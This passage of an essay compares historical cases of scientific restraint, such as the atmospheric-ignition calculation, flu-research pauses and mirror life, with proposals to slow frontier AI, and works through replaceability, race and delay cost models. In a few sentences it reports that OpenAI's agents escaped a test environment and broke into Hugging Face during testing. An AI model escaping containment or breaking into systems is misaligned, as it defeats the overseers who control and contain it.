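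The physicists could check, because they knew how hot gas gains and loses energy. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the fullest version of the argument in a report dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, although colleagues had done earlier calculations before the test. They imagined a patch of burning air and compared two rates:

safety factor = energy the patch loses per second ÷ energy it gains from fusion per second

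The fire can sustain itself only if the safety factor is below 1. Fusing nuclei heat the patch, while fast-moving electrons cool it by giving off radiation that escapes. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such temperatures, so the three physicists assumed a rate much higher than they thought likely. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The safety factor reached its lowest value, about 1.6, at around 100 billion degrees, and no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. Electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which widened the margin further.

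The factor of 1.6 is less thin than it sounds, because it came from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists already knew the July 1945 test couldn't ignite the air when Enrico Fermi took joking bets on whether it would destroy the world. The fear did not delay the project, and given the calculation, there was no reason for a delay.

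Konopinski and his colleagues still asked for more research, because the argument was complicated and they had few experiments to support it. A calculation can also leave out something important. In 1954 scientists from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first bombs, expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

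### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Other scientists on the project feared what governments would do with a working bomb. In June 1945 the physicist James Franck and six colleagues in Chicago, including Leo Szilard, urged the US government not to drop it on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. They expected other countries to need only three or four years to overcome America's head start.

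Five days later, the government's scientific advisers, Compton, Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had refused them. General Groves held on to the petition until August, and Truman probably never saw it.

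The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so Franck's committee had judged the timing well. It is much less clear whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race, since Stalin already had spies inside the project and a programme of his own. But the accuracy of the forecast made no difference to the decision to use the bomb. The scientists had built it for an army at war, which now owned it and did not need their consent. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the project the year before Hiroshima, had no more influence on the bomb's use than those who stayed and petitioned.

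### Two pauses in flu research

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between people. That December the US government asked two journals to withhold the details that would let others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012).

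A month later Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments. Asian Scientist's *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days* (2012) reported 39 signers. Unlike Berg's committee, the signers were mostly responding to other people's fear. They wanted time to explain the research's benefits and safety measures, and to let governments discuss it.

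The pause lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists with official approval should resume. Dutch advisers had accepted an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment, while Canada's public health agency wanted the highest. In January 2013 the researchers declared the moratorium over, although they acknowledged in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that some countries had not yet met its aims. Both ferret papers had already been published in full. The pause gave governments time to review safety, and the United States added a special review for funding this kind of work, but the experiments went ahead.

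The next pause came from the government. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories had accidents with anthrax and H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The director of the NIH later said the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which then received exceptions.

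The funding pause had more force than the voluntary one because scientists who disagreed with it still had to obey it, but it did not bind private companies or foreign governments. Funding resumed in December 2017 under a new rule that sent the riskiest proposals to a government panel. The panel worked in private, and the public learned only from a 2019 news report that it had let two H5N1 projects go ahead. The 2017 rule evidently did not settle the argument, since President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025.

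Nobody has traced an outbreak to the ferret experiments. That is only weak reassurance, because an accident with a 1% chance each year would probably not happen in the first decade.

### Mirror life

Proteins and DNA have a handedness, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might barely detect it. The viruses that limit the numbers of ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

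In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave a group of scientists about $3 million to design and build such a cell, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool". In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists warned against it in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024). They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should not pay for the attempt. Because Adamala had given up a goal of her own, the warning was hard to dismiss as an attack on a rival field.

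The warning has changed opinion faster than it has changed rules. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that "pretty much everyone agrees" with that description, but reports that prevention is proving difficult. Part of the difficulty is deciding where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, and a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help to produce them but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. In November 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) was still introducing policymakers to the subject. It put the creation of mirror life perhaps ten to 30 years away.

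No one yet knows whether this fear is justified, and if scientists keep holding back, no one may ever find out. Scientists have given up little so far, since nobody had a mirror cell or a product that depended on one.

### Five conditions and frontier AI

In *The Asilomar Conference*, Katja Grace, who later ran the AI Impacts surveys, studied Asilomar for lessons about AI. Her questions included how easily the scientists could delay their research and how concrete the problem was. Five conditions help explain the different outcomes.

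| Case | Actors | Money at stake | State rivalry | Can others detect a defector? | Can anyone test the fear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Little yet | Little in open science | Usually, on publication | Yes, within a few years |
| Igniting the atmosphere, 1942–46 | One project | None | Intense | No need, with one project | Yes, by calculation |
| Using the bomb, 1945 | One government | None | Intense | No need, with one government | No |
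| H5N1, 2012 | A few dozen groups | Little | Little | Usually, on publication | Partly |
| Mirror life, 2024 | A few laboratories | Little yet | Little so far | Partly | Partly |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | A handful of companies | Enormous | Intense | Partly | Partly |

The small number of actors favors a slowdown in frontier AI more than any other factor does. Far fewer companies can train a leading model than laboratories could splice DNA in 1974. But even a small group can fail to agree on restraint. In 1939 Szilard asked fellow physicists to keep their findings on chain reactions secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris published anyway, and German scientists read the paper.

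Money and state rivalry are the biggest obstacles to slowing AI the way biologists slowed gene splicing. Cohen and Boyer's universities applied for a patent on gene splicing in 1974, as Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* mentions, but the technique had no practical application when the Asilomar participants met. Frontier labs already sell their models and answer to investors. American and Chinese leaders also treat AI as a contest between their countries, whereas nobody in power described SV40 research that way.

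Detection is harder to judge. Large training runs need data centres too big to hide, but a lab can improve its methods or use a model internally without telling anyone, and it gains no credit by publishing. Secret work makes even the recombinant DNA moratorium look less complete. At the end of Asilomar, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. Nobody at the conference could have known that the Soviet government had recently set up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme whose scientists went on to engineer bacteria that resisted antibiotics.

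Whether the last condition is met depends on the fear. Researchers can test for deception or escapes, but they have no equivalent of Konopinski's safety factor for human extinction.

### Why the comparison may fail

In 2004, Berg wrote that a conference like Asilomar would fail in disputes such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, where economic self-interest and conflicting values dominated. Frontier AI also involves a lot of economic self-interest and conflict over values.

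The biologists' work was also easier to pause. They could defer two types of experiment and continue the rest, whereas an AI lab's general training produces a model's useful and dangerous abilities together. The biologists could also rely on sealed rooms and weakened bacteria for containment. AI labs intend their models to be used outside the lab, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment before anyone chose to release them.

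The opposite objection is that the comparison is too gloomy. The heads of several AI companies have asked for a way to slow down together, which no weapons programme did in 1945, and they control more of their field than Berg ever did. Six famous cases are also too few to show which of the five conditions matters most. Timing alone could explain much of the pattern, since scientists found it easiest to hold back before anyone had built the dangerous thing or made money from it. If so, it is already late for AI developers to hold back, though recursive self-improvement is still at an early stage.

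The labs could still be as specific as the 1974 letter. Berg's committee named the experiments it wanted to defer, explained the danger and called a meeting to decide when the work could resume. The signers of the July statement named no work to defer. A lab that fears recursive self-improvement could publish a list of experiments it will defer and ask its rivals to defer the same ones. The list could include letting a model design and run the training of its successor without human review.

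## Whether restraint by one person or one lab changes anything

A researcher who stops alone, or a lab that slows down alone, has to expect everyone else to carry on. Many worried people keep working for this reason, saying that someone less careful would take over if they stopped. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

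Geoffrey Hinton gave a shorter version of this argument when he left Google in 2023, telling the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Fortune, 2023). The excuse doesn't account for when somebody else would have done it. If another group had made Hinton's discoveries five years later, people would have had five more years to prepare. Lab staff go further than Hinton and claim that their replacements would do the work worse, which may be true of only some jobs.

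### Glover and the weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or running a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found to do those jobs too.

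Yet Glover couldn't simply dismiss the excuse, because he judged actions by their consequences. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, explains that on his view an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. So he tried to show that such actions are rarer than people think.

Some actions seem to make no difference only because their effects are small. Glover imagined 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are eating lunch, with 100 beans on each plate. If every bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each plate, no villager would notice any single theft, but they all go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. Similarly, an engineer who speeds up a dangerous project by a few hours can't excuse it by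 saying that a few hours don't matter, if hundreds of colleagues are doing the same.

This doesn't resolve the case of the weapons scientist, because someone else would do all of the same work if the scientist refused. For that case, Glover looked at the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses can do something useful instead, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle may also lower the field's standing among other scientists. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly has to deceive people every day, and may find it hard not to do the same outside work.

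Glover also described spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same choice, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Coxon's resignation had a little of this effect. It led current staff to admit their own fears in public, but they stayed in their jobs.

Glover accepted that side effects sometimes favour taking the job, for example when the scientist is obscure, has a large family and can't find other work. George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, is in a similar situation, but Glover was less sympathetic than Williams to refusing for the sake of integrity. He thought people could admire someone for refusing to take part without concluding that the refusal was right, because others may suffer as a result.

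In 1984 Derek Parfit, another Oxford philosopher, gave a reply that did not depend on side effects. Suppose two men shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal. Each can truthfully say that his own shot made no difference. Parfit argued that people should also consider the effects of what they do together, a reply that Petersson (2004) discusses in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*. But Parfit later changed his mind, writing in a rough draft that "the mistake was mine" (*What We Together Do*, Parfit, 1988).

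The draft discusses a case that resembles the labs' situation more closely. You and I each choose between A and B. The result is best if we both choose B, second best if we both choose A, and bad if we choose differently. If you are going to choose A, I should choose A too, even though we could have done better by both choosing B. Parfit thought that each of us would then have acted rightly, but that together we would have acted wrongly. Many people at the labs see racing as A and slowing down as B.

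Parfit added that two people who both want the best result, and know this about each other, should each expect the other to choose B. John Schulman's hope that the July statement would create common knowledge rests on similar reasoning. But labs also want to beat each other, so they have less reason for trust than Parfit's pair.

### What one researcher adds

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, treats it as a subtraction. If a charity doctor saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, the doctor makes a difference of one life a week. The same sum works for the speed of AI development:

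effect on pace = what a person adds − what a replacement would add

Over a year, a hypothetical pretraining researcher brings her lab's next model forward by ten days. If she left, the lab would immediately hire someone who would bring it forward by nine days, so by staying she speeds up the lab by only one day.

The answer changes if talent is scarce. If the lab needs four months to find a replacement, the replacement contributes only six days in the first year, and the original researcher's departure slows the lab by four days. The replacement may also come from another frontier lab, which then has a gap of its own. The effect on the pace of the whole field depends on how many fewer capable people are working on AI once all the hiring is over.

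Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, argues that people who turn down jobs are often far from fully replaced. Some companies hire every qualified person they can find, so turning down a job there doesn't free a place for anyone else. In a comment on the post, Benjamin Todd estimated that one more person looking for work in a field typically adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job. If departures work the same way in reverse, the field loses between two and eight of the researcher's ten days when she leaves AI altogether. Another commenter thought companies would gradually lower their standards when good candidates were scarce, which would fill part of the gap. Kuhn and the commenters were mainly discussing finance, and nobody seems to have measured the figure for frontier AI.

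The case for staying is strongest if the researcher is unusually careful. Suppose she still adds ten days of progress but persuades the lab to spend six more days on testing, so she brings the model forward by a net four days. Her replacement would bring it forward by nine and ask for no extra tests, so the model would arrive five days sooner if she left.

But that result depends on the figure of six days, which she has every reason to overestimate. She could check it by naming a test the lab ran, or a launch it postponed, because of her. If she can't think of one, the true figure is probably close to zero.

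MacAskill thinks this subtraction can justify controversial careers, such as engineering for a petrochemical company, but not those he calls reprehensible, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. Capabilities research is legal and may do enormous good, so it looks more like the engineer's job. A researcher who, like Hubinger, puts the chance of human extinction above 10% may be less comfortable with that comparison.

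### What one lab adds

For a lab, the replacement is its nearest rival. In another invented example, the leading lab is about to develop a dangerous capability, and its rival will develop the same one 16 weeks later. If the leader pauses for six weeks, the capability arrives six weeks late. If it pauses for 26 weeks, the rival gets there first and the capability arrives only 16 weeks late. As long as the rival doesn't react:

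delay to the frontier = the shorter of the pause and the lead

| Leader's head start | Leader's pause | Rival's reaction | Delay to the frontier | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | 6 weeks | None | 6 weeks | Leader, by 10 weeks |
| 16 weeks | 26 weeks | None | 16 weeks | Rival, by 10 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks | None | 2 weeks | Rival, by 4 weeks |
| 2 weeks | 6 weeks | Also pauses for 6 weeks | 6 weeks | Leader, by 2 weeks |
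| 16 weeks | 6 weeks | Speeds up by 12 weeks | 4 weeks | Rival, by 2 weeks |

A lab with a lead of several months can slow the frontier by itself for a while, but doing so uses up its lead. A lab in second place can't slow the frontier directly, though slowing down may relieve the pressure on the leader. The rival's reaction can matter as much as the size of the lead. Amodei admits that the leading lab's progress speeds up the others, so a pause by the leader might even slow its rival.

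The effect of withdrawing also depends on who takes over. In 2003 the Canadian company Talisman sold its share of a Sudanese oil project after campaigners accused it of helping to fund the government's war. An Indian state oil company that was less responsive to human rights campaigners bought the share, and Sudan's government kept its oil revenue. A frontier lab that closed would likewise free up researchers, chips and customers for its competitors, some of which might care less about safety.

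### The unilateralist's curse

After Coxon resigned, The Next Web wrote that nobody at the labs believes they can stop alone, "because stopping hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how the least worried can end up in the lead even if nobody is selfish or wants to win.

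Suppose several people could each take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it only if they believe it would do more good than harm. Some will judge it too favourably and others too harshly. If the step is harmful, one person who is too optimistic is enough to cause the harm. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, for example. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, did so, thinking a few would do little harm, and their descendants stripped vast areas of farmland.

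If each of n labs has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful step safe enough, then:

chance that at least one lab takes the step = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of five labs has a 20% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. So there is about a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead, even though each lab has an 80% chance of making the right decision.

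Real labs are not equally cautious, and where each can act alone, the least uneasy one sets the pace. If four labs each have a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 19%. Adding a fifth lab with a 50% chance raises that to 59%. Even if the first four became perfectly careful, it would fall only to 50%.

The formula assumes that the labs make mistakes independently, but they hire each other's staff, run similar tests and read the same papers, so they are likely to misjudge the same steps. If five labs, each with a 20% chance of error, always agreed, the chance that at least one made a mistake would be 20% instead of 67%, but all five would make it together. Rivalry also breaks the assumption, because a lab that hears a competitor is about to go ahead may lower its own standards, which raises p.

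Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their evidence and ask why the others are holding back. Someone who seems to be alone in thinking a step is safe should suspect that they are wrong. If disagreement remains, people can leave the decision to a vote or an institution while keeping their own opinion ("comply in action, defy in thought"). The paper gives the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA as an example.

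A less obvious flaw in a vote among those able to take the step is that it excludes people who never prepared for it because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among frontier labs would leave out everyone who declined to start a lab and everyone who, like Coxon, has left one.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that the other four support. If a slowdown required every lab's consent, the least worried lab could block it and then race ahead.

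Deferring to the group also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. A rule that would have silenced Ellsberg would also silence some researchers with good reasons to speak out about a lab. They suggest that the leak might have been approved in a vote that included outsiders, but then the result depends heavily on who gets to vote.

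### A model of the race

Bostrom and colleagues leave out the wish to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes it in a simple mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when µ is small.

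A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing its choice alone. Consider n teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them trims its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team also becomes more likely to cause a disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when:

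s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

More rivals make every team less careful. A team in a crowded race would probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

Putting µ = 2 and e = 1 into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

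The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A leader far in front can be careful, but a leader with a rival just behind has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Teams that don't know how close their rivals are can't react in this way.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lowering the hostility between teams (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20% when there are five teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. They therefore suggest building trust between teams and merging teams.

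However, extra teams make the race safer if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and a race with more teams is more likely to have a strong winner. Publishing every team's capability can also be safer than letting each team know only its own when skill and enmity both matter little.

These percentages are not forecasts, because they come from a model in which the teams choose their safety level once, the race has a single winner, and no government intervenes. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic had several accidents, survived them and changed their precautions afterwards.

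The result about knowledge also needs careful interpretation, because many people who favour pacing want labs to be able to check on each other. The teams in the model have no agreement to keep, so they can only react to what they learn about a rival. Labs that had agreed on shared limits could use the same information to see whether everyone was complying.

### How close the race really is

In the model, a team's enmity depends on what it believes about its rivals, and those beliefs could be wrong. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China," which can help people justify pushing ahead. He was tentative, but if he is right, some of the pressure to race comes from inside the labs.

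People have misjudged races before. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, which it never came close to doing. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, US intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers and that the United States was ahead.

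The competition in AI is real, though. OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as o1. OpenAI could easily have paused for six weeks without losing that lead, but not for six months. The gap may be quite different now, and comparisons like this one cover only released models. If OpenAI and Anthropic have far stronger models that they haven't released, as their staff told Axios in November, outsiders can't tell how far ahead either company is of the other, or of China. People at each lab also have to guess how strong their rivals' unreleased models are, and they will probably guess high if they are frightened.

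Labs have copied each other's restraint when it required little sacrifice. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by the following May. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in also led Anthropic to check its own records.

Restraint has a weaker record when it requires sacrifice. The Next Web notes that Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic's delay in November followed OpenAI's pause in August. Anthropic might have been imitating OpenAI, but the summer's accidents gave both companies their own reasons to slow down.

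Rivals can benefit when a lab falls behind, as some did in June when a US government order took Anthropic's best models offline. But Anthropic hadn't chosen to stop, and it lost access to a finished product, which probably hurts a business more than starting the next training run late. The episode is therefore better evidence about the effects of withdrawing a model than of delaying one.

Anthropic's present delay is a better test of the claim that restraint only helps rivals. The claim will gain a good example if competitors bring their own training runs forward, and a counterexample if one of them announces a similar delay and gives Anthropic's as a reason.

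## What a delay costs and what it buys

Even if every frontier lab agreed to slow down, someone would still have to choose how long to wait. Unease can't settle that, because a researcher who fears losing control of AI will want to wait, while a patient whose disease AI might cure will want to hurry. Both are afraid of people dying. Sunstein criticized precaution because people notice only one of the dangers, so it helps to include both in the same calculation.

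### A break-even rule

A year's delay is worth it if:

fall in the chance of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy > benefit lost by waiting a year

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Dividing 30 million by 8 billion gives 0.375%, so the expected lives saved equal the lives lost if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.6%. A six-week delay across the whole field would result in about 3.5 million deaths and would have to lower the risk by about 0.04 points to offset them.

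The rule is harder to meet when the starting risk is lower, so two people who accept it and agree on the death toll can still disagree about waiting. For someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of at least 10%, a year's delay would have to remove only about a twenty-fifth of the risk. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, so a year's delay would have to remove nearly all of it.

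The answer also moves with the other assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of a year's delay | Fall in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 million lives | 0.4 points |
| AI would prevent every death | 60 million lives | 0.75 points |
| Clinical trials would hold up the cures for nine of the 12 months anyway | 7.5 million lives | 0.1 points |
| Extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives | 30 million lives | 0.03 points |

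If new treatments take 15 years to reach most patients, a year's delay in AI still sets each treatment back by a year, so the loss is just as large but comes later. The loss is smaller when something other than AI limits progress. For example, if today's models have already suggested more drugs than hospitals can test, getting a stronger model a year sooner would save few extra lives.

Counting future generations makes delay look much better, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a year's wait would do them little harm. But waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other threats, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which safe AI might reduce. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs those threats against the risk from AI itself. In a model like this, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work would remove more risk than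 the other threats add. Binder was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few percent could turn out to be rational.

A delay does more harm than good if it hardly lowers the risk of extinction. For example, a one-year delay that lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points would save 4 million lives on average but lose 30 million.

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He spent years warning that AI might cause human extinction and still takes that risk seriously, but in this paper he counts only the interests of people alive now.

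He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face only the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore lengthens the average life if:

(1 − chance that AI kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

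This holds for any risk below about 97%. That threshold is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The comparison is also with never building superintelligence, whereas the people who want to slow frontier labs want to build it later.

Bostrom's next model is more useful because it allows for waiting. Each year some people die, but safety work also removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

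| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate pace. If the work is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little.

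However, the death rate behind these numbers is too high for short delays. Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years by assuming that one person in 40 dies each year, or 200 million people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or one person in 130. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by two points. At Bostrom's death rate, the loss from deaths during that year is also about two points, and the best wait is only eight months. At the real rate, the loss is about 0.6 points, and the best wait is around ten years. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, but over the next few years the model overstates the loss from waiting about threefold.

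Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work advances steadily. He expects it to go fastest once researchers have the dangerous system to study, and to slow down after the easiest discoveries have been made. In his eight scenarios, the system arrives immediately or up to 20 years from now, and safety work lowers the risk in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% today, the best pause once the system exists ranges from zero to 1.3 years. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop the capability quickly, then pause before full deployment.

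This is closer to Amodei's position than it first appears. If the labs' unreleased models are as hard to contain as staff told Axios, the time for Bostrom's pause may have come. But in his model the danger from the AI comes at launch, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. A lab that can't safely contain a system while studying it would have to pause before building it.

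Bostrom also points out that the best date for superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want it sooner. Most lab researchers are young and well paid, and can wait longer than a 75-year-old with cancer.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and what living people want. Häggström thinks most people would refuse to risk everyone's death in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Another critic, commenting on the paper online, observed that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality.

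Bostrom replied in the online discussion that he wouldn't defend counting only living people as the correct view, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He also said that people can study the effects of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is fair, but it means the waiting times in his tables are not recommendations. Giving future people even modest weight usually favors a longer wait.

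### Jones's trade between wealth and survival

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for becoming richer. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Jones calls the risk figures he tries "completely made up". People should go on using the AI until:

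value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

The right-hand side is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, so the left-hand side starts at 6. That value rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and extra money matters less to them.

How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1%. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If well-being levels off towards a ceiling instead, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't start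 in either case.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start and adds the possibility that AI halves the death rate. The highest risk worth taking is then:

| How quickly extra money loses its value | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Quickly | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Very quickly | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

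If the benefit of extra money falls quickly as people get richer, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk to life. Longer lives justify a much bigger risk, because people are then risking life to gain more of it. Medical progress is therefore a far better argument for speed than economic growth.

In the middle row, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. This increase depends on the choice being now or never. If people can wait and still get the longer lives later, future generations lose almost nothing by the delay.

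Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people would think it much worse.

Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) adds some of what Jones omitted. Jones's first model has no economic growth without AI, which makes AI look more valuable than it is. When Houlden lets the economy grow at 2% a year without AI, the best period for using AI falls from 37 years to 15 in one case. He also models a six-month pause that cuts AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause usually does slightly more harm than good, losing around 0.4% of the value of the future. It helps only when extra money keeps much of its value and either people care a lot about the future or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. But the biggest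 gain is 3.27%, about eight times those losses.

Safety spending may be a cheaper way to reduce the risk than waiting. By American estimates, a life is worth about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones (2025) concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that in most of the scenarios he considers, this would justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's risks, even without counting future generations. Spending also makes a delay more useful, because more people can work on safety during it.

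### What labs would do with the time

Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He gives no figure, but under the break-even rule, a two-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points. That is a modest target if the danger is as serious and current models are as informative as he says.

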